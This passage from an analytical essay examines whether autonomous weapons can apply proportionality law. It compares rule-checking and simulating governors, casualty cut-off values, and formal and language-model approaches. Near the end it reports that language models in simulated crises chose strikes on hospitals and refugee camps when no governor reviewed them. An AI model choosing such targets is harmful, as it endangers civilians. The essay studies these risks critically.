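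The exchange rate is harder still, even when the comparison is only between human lives. Zając discusses an American captain who was under fire with two wounded men and launched missiles at a building that he knew contained a mother and child. The philosopher Thomas Hurka would accept such a trade, though others would not, because he thinks an army may weigh its own soldiers' lives against enemy civilians' lives at roughly one to one. Bohrer and Osiel, in *Proportionality in Military Force*, set out three rival positions. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin put the safety of soldiers first, Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer give priority to civilians of any nationality, and David Luban counts all lives equally.

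Lawyers and philosophers also disagree about how to count the harm. Provost and Wijenayake (2024) argue in *Collateral kids* that harm to a child should weigh more than harm to an adult. Zając rejects ranking civilians this way because it could encourage soldiers to see lower-ranked civilians as fair targets.

Suppose an attack would save six soldiers and kill eight civilians. At an exchange rate of two civilian deaths per soldier saved, the limit is 12 deaths and the governor approves the attack, but at one to one the limit is six and the governor refuses. Refining the estimate from eight deaths to 7.6 changes neither decision. Zając thinks plausible exchange rates can differ by a factor of ten or more, which is far larger than the error of a decent blast model. Better prediction therefore matters most in clear cases, such as when it shows that a quiet street has a full school on it.

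Zając objects that the verbal categories in Arkin's table, and in another writer's simpler three-by-three version, only move the vagueness from "excessive" to words such as "low" and "moderate".

The law tolerates some of this vagueness. It forbids excessive harm, and the commentators Zając cites do not regard close calls as violations. Haque would instead have soldiers refrain from any attack that is not clearly proportionate. A governor could reflect this dispute by using two exchange rates. It would approve attacks that pass the strict rate, refuse those that fail the lenient one and send the rest to a person. If the drone had lost contact with its commanders, Haque's position would require it to hold fire in those remaining cases.

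Nallur (2020) wrote in a survey of machine ethics, *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, that "no known ethical governor would be able to perform the inference required" to assess proportionality. Arkin's governor had been assessing proportionality for a decade by then, but it did so by looking up a limit that a person had entered. If inference means working out from the facts of a case how much harm is too much, Nallur was right. Since 2020, researchers have turned the legal tests into formulas and armed forces have used AI in more of their targeting, but neither development has produced a program that can justify its own value of k.

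### Limits that people set in advance

For years the US military used a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander had to ask a higher level for approval. It did not define which strikes were lawful. The value was sometimes zero. It was reportedly 30 in the invasion of Iraq, and in the campaign against Islamic State it varied with the type of target and how built-up the area was. By 2018 the Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine, describing them as ineffective.

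In December 2024 the New York Times reported on Israel's limits on how many civilians a strike in Gaza could endanger. Immediately after Hamas-led gunmen killed 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli military let mid-ranking officers order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk, according to ThePrint's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. Ynet reports that earlier limits had mostly been zero, sometimes five and rarely ten or more. The New York Times also found that senior commanders had occasionally approved strikes on Hamas leaders that they knew would each endanger more than 100 civilians.

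An order of 8 October also set a cumulative limit of 500 civilians a day, which the military removed two days later. Israeli military sources said the limit was a precaution meant to restrict the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, warned that officers might have understood it as a quota.

The Israeli military acknowledged that it had changed its rules of engagement after the attack. But it maintained that its methods had always been lawful, according to Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*. The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* reports that the military also said Hamas embeds itself among civilians.

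These limits applied to human officers, not autonomous weapons, but a governor that compares a prediction with a fixed limit would work the same way. The Gaza reports point to three weaknesses it would share.

A limit on expected harm protects people only if the estimate is right. Firstpost's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* reports that Israeli officers often predicted harm with a "crude statistical model" based on phone use. If a building normally houses 80 people and phone traffic in the area has fallen by three quarters, a model of this kind might estimate that 20 people remain, and a limit of 20 would allow the strike. But if the traffic fell because the phone masts had lost power, all 80 may be at home.

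A limit for each strike also doesn't restrict the total number of civilians put at risk. With a limit of 20 per strike, 100 strikes could put 2,000 civilians at risk, and a governor that reviews one proposal at a time would approve each strike without counting the earlier ones.

Finally, a single order can change thousands of later decisions. In a fleet of drones, the limit would be one entry in the rules of engagement. Raising or lowering it would take seconds, and no pilot would be there to object. Firstpost reports that the Israeli military halved its limit for low-level targets from November 2023.

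Zając nevertheless defends fixed limits for some autonomous weapons. For a strike on a particular target, commanders would decide how much civilian harm it justified, and the weapon would abort if its estimate exceeded that limit. For common equipment such as tanks, they would set the limit, or "price tag," for each sector of the front and revise it every few days. The weapon would count only the general benefit of destroying a tank and ignore any special importance of the one it was targeting, which should make it more cautious than a human crew.

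One critic objects that nobody can know in advance what a radar station will be worth at a particular moment. Zając replies that artillery shells and torpedoes also take time to arrive, so commanders always judge a target's value a little ahead of the strike. Another objection is that no factory is worth a definite number of civilians. The reply is that people can still agree on outer bounds. Killing 100 civilians to destroy one tank is nearly always excessive, while killing one civilian usually is not.

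That reply supports a low limit for clear cases, but not a limit near the top of the range, where reasonable people disagree. The promised caution also depends entirely on the limit, because a weapon that ignores a tank's special importance will still kill 20 people if the limit for that tank is 20.

### Attempts to compute the judgement

*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) replaces Arkin's table with formulas. It builds on the legal tests in an earlier position paper by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers. The hypothetical system lists the available decisions, each combining a target, a weapon and a way of delivering it. It removes attacks on protected people and objects, then predicts the possible results of the remaining decisions. It gives each result one score for military advantage and another for civilian wellbeing.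 For each decision, it then averages each score over the possible results, weighted by probability, as in the textbook formula for expected harm.

A decision must pass five tests:

- No other decision offers the same advantage with less harm to civilians.
- The harm is not excessive, according to a proportionality coefficient.
- No other decision has a better ratio of advantage to harm.
- The result meets the commander's minimum goals.
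- The weapon complies with arms treaties.

If several decisions pass, the system prefers the one with the greatest military advantage.

This improves on Arkin's search because it compares all the weapons and targets before choosing. But the printed proportionality test is reversed. An attack passes if its military advantage is no greater than the coefficient multiplied by the civilian score, and a high civilian score means little harm. With a coefficient of 5 and a civilian score of 1, an attack with an advantage of 3 passes, while one that does the same harm for an advantage of 10 fails. The written description of the rule is correct, so the reversed test is presumably a slip.

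The averaging causes a deeper problem because the model averages the civilian score, which is inversely proportional to harm, instead of the harm itself. Suppose a designer takes "inversely proportional" literally and sets the score at 1 divided by the number of deaths. A strike that will certainly kill two people scores 0.5. A strike with a 90% chance of killing one person and a 10% chance of killing 40 scores 0.90, which ranks it as much safer, although it kills 4.9 people on average.

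The model also lets designers ignore very unlikely outcomes. If a simulator splits a 10% chance of a building collapse into 20 slightly different versions, each with a 0.5% chance, a 1% cut-off would remove them all. A designer could avoid both problems by averaging the harm itself and grouping similar outcomes before applying the cut-off. A follow-up paper, *Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices* (2024), discusses how to bring uncertainty into the test.

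Zurek and colleagues think that the main difficulty is scoring the results. Any commander would prefer five civilian deaths to ten, but commanders may disagree about whether it is worse to destroy a museum full of art or a hotel with guests in it. Designers could write the scores as formulas or train a program on examples that people have labelled, but either way the program would reproduce somebody's values. Zurek and colleagues also leave open the value of the coefficient that separates excessive harm from acceptable harm, which is the same exchange rate as before.

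Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, ask whether a program could work out the weights by itself. A commander's computer may simulate too many situations for a person to judge every ethical trade-off. They assume someone has already found an acceptable score for each ethical concern, and derive the weights from how much the scores vary between simulations.

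Three methods were tested on synthetic data for an autonomous weapon in two scenarios. The "force protection" score represents the military advantage of engaging, and a higher "proportionality" score means the weapon is more likely to be permitted to engage. In scenario 1, the average score was 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality. In scenario 2, it was 8 for force protection and 10 for proportionality.

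| Basis of the weights | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 total | Scenario 2 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How evenly the variation is spread | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Difference from an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Comparison with the other attribute | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

The total is meant to show in which scenario using the weapon is more favourable. Scenario 1 has the more favourable total under two methods, and scenario 2 does under the method with human input. Akay and colleagues rightly conclude that human judgement is important, but this method uses it strangely. The expert estimated how the variation in each score would divide between the scenarios. Proportionality received a weight of 0.93 because the expert's estimate for it was further from the simulated figure, not because the expert thought it mattered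 more. If the estimate had been exactly right, the weight would have been zero.

Akay and colleagues also reason that if casualties are high in every scenario, they should receive less weight because they do not help distinguish the options. That makes sense for ranking options that are all acceptable. But proportionality also limits how much civilian harm a military gain can justify. If every option would kill 50 civilians for a minor gain, the lawful choice is to reject them all. In the main proposal, a commander picks from the final options and could do so. Akay and colleagues also suggest, however, that an autonomous weapon could use the same weights to decide whether to fire. It would then need a separate rule to enforce the limit.

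### Should anyone delegate the decision?

Some lawyers think that weapons do not have to make proportionality calculations. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that no rule in the laws of war requires them to. The duty falls on the people who plan and decide on attacks, and they can fulfil it before launch.

Another argument for delegation is that people are biased judges of proportionality. Zając points out that commanders tend to overestimate the advantage of their preferred moves and to value their own troops above enemy civilians. A pilot with a fixed casualty limit may also lower the casualty estimate so that the strike can go ahead. A program has no such motive, although it can inherit a bias from its data. Chapa (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, adds that armed forces have a moral duty to improve commanders' predictions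 of the good and harm an attack will do, whenever they can. This is a strong reason to build better estimators, but not a reason to let them make the final decision.

The case against delegation is based on the kind of judgement proportionality requires. Taylor Woodcock concludes, in the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023), that this judgement is contextual, qualitative and value-based, and that current systems lack the capacity for it. *The law of targeting’s mechanisation and objectivisation* describes a tension between the fairly indeterminate law and AI's need for clear parameters. The usual legal standard, what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time, leaves room for factors nobody listed in advance.

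Keeping a person in charge may not be enough to preserve that judgement. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) warns that heavy reliance on computational models could displace it and make civilian harm seem normal. A commander who reads "18 expected deaths, limit 20" may ask only whether 18 is below 20, and not whether the target is worth any deaths. Geairon argues that decision-support systems leave the legal rules unchanged but alter what counts as foreseeable in practice. That could help protect civilians, since a commander whose software had predicted deaths from a power cut could hardly claim that they were unforeseeable. It could also weaken their protection if staff came to treat any harm the software missed as unforeseeable.

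Much of this disagreement disappears if the program can only refuse to attack. A commander judges a particular attack and sets a limit on the harm it may cause. The drone estimates the harm again just before release and aborts if the estimate exceeds that limit. It has authority to stop an attack that a person has approved, but not to decide that more deaths would be acceptable. Woodcock's objection applies mainly to a drone that finds its own targets and looks up how much harm is allowed for each.

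The commander's judgement could still go out of date. Zając notes that a railway link will probably be as important tomorrow as it is today, but that a building at the centre of an enemy's defences may lose its importance within an hour. Each limit would therefore need an expiry time that suits the target. Without one, a drone could correctly predict three deaths, within its limit of five, and bomb a building that the enemy had already left.

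## Which design copes better with situations its designers did not foresee?

An expiry time deals with a change that a commander can expect, such as the enemy leaving a building, but nobody can set one for a situation they haven't imagined.

An unforeseen situation can defeat a governor in three ways. First, the governor's rules may not mention an important fact. If the drone's cameras show that the men in the back of an enemy lorry have their hands tied, but no constraint refers to prisoners, the governor cannot use that information. Second, the sensors may fail to label a fact, such as that doctors are treating the wounded in a warehouse with no red cross on the roof. Third, the attack may have an effect that the internal model does not include. A simulation of blast and fragments would not predict that a bomb will burst a tank of chlorine and poison people in the next street.

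A new constraint would protect the prisoners but not the patients in the warehouse, because the governor would have no data showing they were there. Better cameras might detect the patients but would not show where chlorine drifts.

Nallur calls a machine "ethically complete" if it can deal ethically with every situation, including those its designer did not anticipate. Nallur expects systems with rules fixed in advance to struggle with new situations. A simulator has the same problem, because someone also has to decide in advance what goes into its internal model.

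### Treating missing facts as false

A program that reasons from a list of facts needs a policy for facts that are not on the list. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) distinguishes two such policies. Under the open-world assumption, the program accepts only what it can prove and draws no conclusion from a missing fact. Under the closed-world assumption, it treats any statement it cannot prove as false. People make the closed-world assumption when they read a railway timetable. If it lists no train at 3 a.m., they conclude that there isn't one. According to the textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, this is safe only if the program knows everything relevant about the world. A railway company meets that condition for its own trains, but an army does not, because it never knows every building where someone is treating the wounded.

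Arkin's governor appears to rely on the closed-world assumption. A prohibition or an obligation becomes true only if the matching assertions are on the blackboard. A missing fact therefore has the same effect as a forgotten rule. The drone holds its fire if an obligation depended on the missing fact, but loses a safeguard if a prohibition did.

The rule-checking design is cautious about unfamiliar targets but not about unfamiliar surroundings. If the drone meets a farm tractor with steel plates welded to its sides, it does not fire, because the mission's obligations cover only convoys, tanks and groups of soldiers. That may be a false refusal, but it is the less dangerous error. If an ordinary enemy convoy is beside the warehouse full of patients, the convoy satisfies the obligation and the hospital prohibition is not triggered, so the governor approves the attack unless its damage estimator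 happens to count the warehouse as occupied.

A designer could apply the open-world assumption to prohibitions, so that the drone may fire only after proving that no hospital is nearby. This would be very restrictive. Suppose a classifier can rule out a hospital in any one building with 99% confidence, and its errors are independent. The chance that it is right about every building is 95% for five buildings, 82% for 20 and only 5% for 300. A governor that required 95% confidence for the whole area could hardly ever approve a large bomb in a town.

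The treaty's presumption of civilian use suggests a less drastic fix. A governor can safely treat a missing fact as false if the fact would permit an attack, but not if it would forbid one. It could therefore count every building as inhabited unless it has evidence that the building is empty or in military use. The damage estimate would then include the patients in the warehouse as ordinary residents, although the governor would still have no record that they were too ill to leave.

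### When the words of a rule run out

Even with complete information, a rule's words would not settle every case. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this "open texture". *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, his chapter on the nature of legal rules, points out that law mostly refers to classes of people, acts, things and circumstances, so it works only if people can recognise particular cases as members of those classes.

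Hart's example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. He thought that such a rule has a core of clear applications surrounded by a penumbra of uncertain ones (Schauer, 2008, *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*). A car is clearly a vehicle, while a bicycle is less certain. Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958, replied that a rule's wording alone can never determine the outcome. His counterexample, quoted in *Legal Theory*, is a Second World War truck in perfect working order that some residents want to put on a pedestal in the park as a memorial.

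Both problems affect a governor. "Enemy convoy" clearly covers 12 army lorries in a line, but it may or may not cover two lorries towing a broken-down bus. A close military equivalent of Fuller's truck is the old tank that many towns display on a plinth. As a monument, it makes no contribution to military action, so it is not a lawful target. But a perception system could correctly label it a tank with 99% confidence, and an order to attack enemy tanks might seem to cover it.

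Hart expected courts and officials to settle uncertain cases by balancing the interests involved. A drone must act before any court can hear the case, and its program will return true or false for the lorries and the bus just as it does for the 12 lorries. Classification confidence does not reveal the difficulty either, because it measures doubt about what an object is, not about whether a rule should apply to it.

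### Arkin's reply: keep the mission narrow

Arkin (2015) calls the restriction to narrow missions "bounded morality", meaning that the system keeps to moral standards only in the situations it was designed for. One such mission is guarding a perimeter in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. The robots would work alongside soldiers, and people could override them during the mission. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin expects robots to outperform soldiers under such conditions, "but not soon and not easily". He lists recognising people who are hors de combat among the problems still to solve.

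Governors that reason with explicit symbols, as Arkin's does, should cope better with narrow missions, where designers can identify more of the relevant facts in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes a common criticism of classical AI, which also reasons this way, that its successes came in areas such as chess, where designers know all the potentially relevant facts beforehand.

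But limiting a robot's mission does not limit the situations it will meet. A chess program never meets a new kind of piece, while a robot sent to clear rooms may find a woman in labour. The demilitarised zone is the most predictable setting because it contains few civilians. Even there, a soldier running across the line may be attacking or defecting.

The robot also has to be able to check the limits. It can compare its position with a map and the time with a clock, but its sensors may be wrong about whether civilians are present. Arkin's proposal works best if a person confirms that the conditions hold and withdraws the robot when they no longer do. If the robot could reliably recognise on its own that it had left the situations it was built for, designers would already have solved much of the problem of novelty.

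### Finding hazards that nobody listed

Simulation has an advantage in situations that designers did not foresee. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018) notes that conventional safety analysis requires designers to anticipate every hazard. This becomes less feasible when a robot works among people in unknown surroundings. A simulator can discover hazards while the robot is running. For example, it can use the positions and speeds of five moving robots to predict a collision that no designer anticipated.

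The corridor results support this, although the robot was not perfectly safe. In 54 runs with real robots, the engine reduced the share of time the robot spent within 22 cm of another robot from 25% to 2%, but lengthened its average journey from about 20 seconds to 32.

The researchers also ran the experiment 88 times entirely inside the simulator, so that the engine's internal model matched its world almost exactly. The share of unsafe time was then only 0.3%. The difference between 0.3% and 2% roughly indicates how much small mismatches increase unsafe time, even in an arena where cameras tracked every robot precisely. The estimate is rough because the researchers discarded simulated runs in which robots got stuck, usually on walls. A battlefield would contain much larger mismatches, including effects that the model omits.

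### The frame problem

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described what they called the frame problem. A program that reasons in logic needs rules for what an action leaves unchanged as well as for what it changes. Suppose its only rules are that painting an object changes its colour and that moving an object changes its position. If someone paints a chair blue and then moves it into the garden, the program cannot conclude that the chair is still blue, because it has no rule that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged.

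A designer could fix this by listing everything that each action leaves unchanged. With M actions and N properties, that may need almost M × N extra statements, so a drone with 30 actions and 1,000 recorded facts would need nearly 30,000. Researchers largely solved this technical problem by having programs assume by default that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does.

That default assumes that any effect not listed does not occur, just as the closed-world assumption treats any fact not stated as false. It suits some actions better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that people who agree that painting one object leaves most of a room unchanged would probably concede that detonating a bomb does not.

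Philosophers use the same name for the wider problem of how a reasoner can pick out the consequences that matter without examining all the others. Dennett (1984) explains it in *Cognitive Wheels* with a story about three robots. The first, R1, has to rescue its spare battery from a room that contains a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this but had not worked out that pulling the wagon out would also bring the bomb.

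The designers then build R1D1, which checks its plans for side effects. It proves that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and the bomb explodes as it starts another useless proof. Their next robot, R2D1, sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones. The bomb goes off while R2D1 is still outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore.

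A physics simulator avoids R1D1's mistake because it does not calculate the colour of the walls unless someone has programmed it to. It is more like R1, because it calculates only the effects that its designers included and treats everything else as unchanged.

Designers can't include everything in a simulation, and what is relevant depends on the situation. A buried power cable makes no difference to most attacks on a road, but it matters a great deal if it supplies an operating theatre. To know that the simulation should include this cable, someone must already suspect that cutting it could kill people.

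Human planners have the same difficulty, and Dennett describes the frame problem as one that people share with AI. The legal test also covers only what an attacker could expect. A governor therefore does not have to foresee everything, but it should not miss a consequence that an ordinary staff officer would notice, and that takes general knowledge of how the world works. In *Towards robots with common sense*, Winfield (2024) argues that simulation is a practical starting point for giving social robots an artificial common sense. Designers could now also try to get such knowledge from a language model. Winfield's experiments cover safety and simple ethical behaviours, which require much less knowledge than recognising what a town's hospital depends on.

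### How far ahead, and in how much time?

A simulator also has a time budget. If it runs v times faster than real time, has T seconds to decide and looks h seconds ahead, the number of options it can test is

N = vT / h

The e-puck's limit of 30 options follows from this formula. The same computer, simulating at 600 times real time, would need 36 seconds per option to look six hours ahead. Modern computers are much faster, but a model of a town with its people, buildings and power supply would also take much longer to run than a model of six small robots.

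In the corridor, the researchers saved time by ignoring destinations and other robots outside an "attention area" around the robot. On average this left about nine of the 18 possible actions to simulate. The engine also looked between 7.5 and 15 seconds ahead, going further when an action seemed safe. These shortcuts work when everything that can hurt the robot is nearby and slow. But damage to an electricity substation can harm patients many kilometres away, well outside any attention area a designer would draw around the target.

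A longer horizon is not always better. Prediction errors grow with time, and the corridor paper warns that a robot that looks far enough ahead would be paralysed, because it would predict that every action eventually leads to danger. As an illustration, suppose each simulated minute adds an independent 2% chance that the forecast contains some harm to a civilian. The chance is 18% after ten minutes and 70% after an hour, so a governor that blocked any action with predicted harm would block most actions if it simulated an hour ahead.

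The researchers suggest giving later dangers less weight. This prevents paralysis but can hide the effects that a longer forecast should reveal. If the weight of a death falls by 1% for every minute of delay, a patient who dies six hours after a power cut counts less than 3% as much as a person who dies in the blast. A weapon would need to discount for uncertainty about whether the death will happen, not for the delay itself.

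The engine also simplified each forecast by having the robot keep to one action throughout, although in reality the robot could choose again every half second. With 30 options at each of the 20 steps in a ten-second forecast, there are 30²⁰ possible sequences, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹. The researchers left open how to handle so many sequences and suggested random sampling as one approach. Sampling saves time but may miss a rare sequence that ends in disaster.

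### Opponents who adapt

An enemy can deliberately create situations the designers did not foresee. Suppose a simulator has learned that 80% of fighters, but only 10% of civilians, stay in a building after a warning shot. If half the people in such buildings are fighters, the probability that someone who stays is a fighter is 89%. Once the fighters notice that drones attack those who stay, they start leaving with the families. If only 10% of fighters now stay, the correct probability is 50%, but the governor still calculates 89%, even though the people who remain may be those who cannot walk.

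The simulator could account for this by modelling an enemy who predicts the drone's behaviour. With 30 enemy responses to each of the drone's 30 actions, it would have to test 900 combinations, or 27,000 if it also tested 30 drone replies to each response. It would still need information about what the enemy had learned so far.

An enemy can discover fixed rules even more easily, by watching what the drone refuses to attack. But an enemy normally uses that knowledge to cause a refusal, for instance by parking lorries beside a museum. The drone then lets a lawful target escape, although the museum is in more danger than before if weapons without a governor are also operating nearby. A misled forecast can more easily make the governor permit an attack it should forbid, as it does for the people who stay behind.

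### Is there a mathematical limit?

More data and faster computers could ease many of these difficulties, but Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, argue that one limit will remain whatever engineers do. They construct four variations on the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about a runaway tram. In one, you see a saboteur pulling a lever to send the tram towards some workers, and you can stop her only by shooting her. Unknown to you, rust has jammed the switch, so the shot would injure her needlessly, a mistake a person would make as easily as a machine.

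The last example from Englert and colleagues is meant to pose a problem only for machines. An engineer who may be a saboteur delivers software for controlling the switch. A robot may read all the code and has unlimited time to decide. It must detain the engineer if any signal could make the software send a train onto a track where people are working, and release her otherwise. Englert and colleagues prove that no program can always make this decision correctly.

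The proof starts from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Suppose a perfect checker could always solve it. Somebody could then write a program that takes another program's code, uses the checker to determine whether that program would stop when given its own code, and does the opposite. Given its own code, this new program would stop if and only if it did not stop. This is a contradiction, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

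The next step turns any instance of the halting problem into switch software. Given a program B and an input y, one can write software that responds to a signal of n digits by running B on y for n steps, and directs the train towards the workers only if B has stopped by then. This software always finishes in time roughly proportional to the signal's length. Some signal leads to disaster if and only if B eventually stops. A robot that could judge all switch software could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

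Englert and colleagues correctly show that no program can judge every possible piece of software for signals of every length. This has little bearing on whether a governor should approve a strike, because it does not show that any particular decision is impossible. They also do not claim that people would do better. Arkin's governor tests a limited list of true-or-false statements, and a simulator with a ten-second horizon stops after ten simulated seconds, so neither has to solve the halting problem.

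Even the switch software becomes decidable if signals have a maximum length, because the robot could try them all. With 64 binary digits, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ signals, and testing them at a billion per second would take roughly 585 years. A real weapon is therefore limited by time, and Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of time limits and the rarity of hard cases need separate study.

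The theorem also allows a machine to err only on the side of caution. A robot that released the engineer only when it had a proof that her software was safe would never release a saboteur, but it would detain some innocent engineers. Similarly, a governor can avoid one kind of false permission by accepting more false refusals. This does not help in the military example, in which drones land on suspicious vehicles, inspect the autopilot code and must destroy a convoy if the code is malicious. If the drones refuse to act, the convoy may go on to kill people.

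Englert and colleagues use the result to support a ban on autonomous weapons. The jammed switch is a better reason for caution than the theorem, because weapons will often act on incomplete information but will very rarely need to analyse an enemy's source code.

### Four cases

The table shows how both designs handle four unforeseen situations. In each, the mission's orders cover the target. The rule checker works like Arkin's, and the simulator assigns value to hitting fighters and counts harm to civilians against an attack.

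| Case | What the designers missed | Rule-checking governor | Outcome-simulating governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers attend a funeral at an unmapped cemetery | The sensors cannot label the cemetery | False permission under the mission's own rules, because the landmark prohibition stays false | Same error, because damage to graves has no score |
| A soldier surrenders to a drone with an unfamiliar gesture | The sensors cannot label the gesture | False permission, because no assertion says that he has surrendered | False permission if it still counts him as a fighter, though it may choose to wait |
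| A strike on an army radio station cuts a hospital's power | The internal model has no electricity grid | False permission if the harm was foreseeable and excessive, because the hospital is outside the blast | Same error, unless the model includes the grid and looks hours ahead |
| Villagers run towards a burning army lorry as the drone prepares to bomb it | No rule mentions people who are about to arrive | False permission, because it counts only those already nearby | Correct refusal if it predicts that they will keep running, false permission if it assumes that people flee from fire |

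The funeral is the least serious case legally, since soldiers remain lawful targets at a graveside. If families are standing among them, either design could estimate the likely civilian deaths without knowing that the place is a cemetery.

In the second case, the soldier lays his rifle and helmet on the ground and sits down with his back to the drone. A human observer could probably work out that he is surrendering. The rule checker cannot, because its surrender rule depends on an assertion that the perception system never produces. The simulator might spare him, but only because a seated man is unlikely to escape, so waiting carries little risk and gives a person time to look at the video. If the drone had another urgent target, the simulator might have it shoot him at once.

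If the hospital has a generator with fuel for four hours, a simulator with a ten-minute horizon would predict no deaths, even if it modelled the town's entire power grid. To predict deaths after the fuel runs out, it would need a longer horizon and a single model that includes the grid, the generator and the patients' dependence on electricity.

Simulation does best with the villagers, because it can predict where they will be when the bomb lands. If they are 140 metres from the lorry and running towards it at 4 metres a second, and the bomb takes 25 seconds to fall, they will be 40 metres from the lorry when it lands. Its fragments can kill within 60 metres, yet nobody was inside that area when the drone released it. Arkin's demonstration did not test this problem, because the taxi near the convoy was parked.

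A rule could also solve this problem by making the governor block the strike whenever anyone is close enough to reach the danger area before impact, which here means within 60 + 25 × 4 = 160 metres. This would be safer than a forecast because it does not depend on guessing where the villagers want to go. But somebody has to think of the rule first, whereas a simulator that already models movement needs no special instruction about villagers and burning lorries.

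All four cases combine a familiar target with unfamiliar circumstances, which puts the rule checker at a disadvantage. It does better with the armoured tractor, where it holds fire because no obligation applies. A simulator would have to put a value on destroying the tractor, and might fire if it treated it as a kind of tank. Simulation therefore copes better than rule checking with new combinations of familiar things, but worse with unfamiliar targets. Neither copes well with a sign the sensors cannot read or an effect the model leaves out.

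A simulator could also help a governor detect unfamiliar situations. The corridor engine discarded its old forecasts every half second, but a weapon could keep them and compare them with events. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* mentions work by Millard and colleagues that compared simulated and real behaviour to detect faults in robots. A model that assumes the villagers will flee predicts that they will be 180 metres from the lorry after ten seconds. If they are only 100 metres away, the model does not fit them and the drone should hold its fire. This works only if the mismatch appears before the drone releases the bomb, so it would not help in the hospital case, where the lights go out afterwards.

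## Can a language model do the checking or the predicting?

Both designs failed in the cases of the surrendering soldier and the hospital without power because the governor lacked knowledge that any staff officer has. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain a lot of this general knowledge because developers train them on enormous amounts of text. Many can also process images. A governor could use one to check rules or to predict outcomes.

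A language model used as a rule reader would receive the law, the rules of engagement and a description of the scene in ordinary words, and answer whether the proposed attack complies. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) explores this approach for robots, putting plain-language safety rules at the start of the model's instructions. The aim is to avoid the rule checker's dependence on facts that somebody listed. A language model could apply "do not attack anyone who is hors de combat" to the bound prisoners in the enemy lorry without further programming. It might also work out that an order to destroy enemy tanks does not cover the tank on the plinth, although it cannot remove the open texture of the words.

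A language model used as a predictor would list the likely consequences of each action. This is meant to address the frame problem, which arises here because the simulator treats everything outside its internal model as unchanged. For a proposed drone strike on an electricity substation, the language model could include the effect on hospital ventilators, even if no engineer had put them in the simulation. A physics program would still have to calculate the blast, because the language model's answer would be in words.

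### Choosing targets without a governor

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested which targets language models choose when nothing reviews their choices. It ran 90 simulated crises, 30 for each of three models. In each crisis, six invented nations, all run by the same model, fought an air conflict over 14 turns in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Each turn, a nation could choose up to three of 30 possible actions. Fifteen of these were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets and five on "dual-use" targets, such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces.

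| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crises with at least one civilian strike | 66.7% | About a third | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per crisis | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per crisis | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target a casualty figure based on historical attacks, such as 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall treats this average as a measure of how much civilian harm the models tolerate. However, a small change in behaviour can produce a similar rise. If a hospital replaced one in every 20 of the early targets, the average would go from 16.5 to about 26.

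These numbers depend heavily on the set-up. Half the options on the menu were strikes, which may encourage aggression, as Drinkall acknowledges, and no human players faced the same crises for comparison. Newer models have also replaced all three models.

More importantly for governor design, the experiment did not include a governor. The civilian targets had labels such as "Civilian Hospital" and "Refugee Camp", so a rule checker with five prohibitions would have blocked every civilian strike. It would not have settled the dual-use strikes, because each of those needs a proportionality judgement. Dual-use strikes were far more common and differed little between the models.

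### Knowing the law and following it

Language models do well on legal exams. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on the US military's law of war manual, its ethics regulation and a text on rules of engagement. Average scores ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%, while guessing among the three options would give about 33%. No model refused to answer more than 1.7% of the questions.

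One question describes an attack that will probably cause 15 civilian casualties for a "significant" military advantage. The correct option restates the rules on proportionality and precautions, so a model can pick it without deciding whether 15 casualties are excessive, a judgment a governor would have to make. The question also mentions "doctrine on civilian harm", so the model does not have to work out which part of the law applies. Models scored lower when they had to weigh competing values or apply proportionality under uncertainty. Johns and colleagues interpret high scores as competence on structured questions, "not as readiness for autonomous use".

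*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing conduct. It turned engagements from wars since 1945 into 136 anonymous scenarios and had nine models write a plan for each. Three experts in military law broke the law into checklists, and three language models used these to mark the plans by majority vote. All three judges were among the nine models tested, so each helped to mark its own plans.

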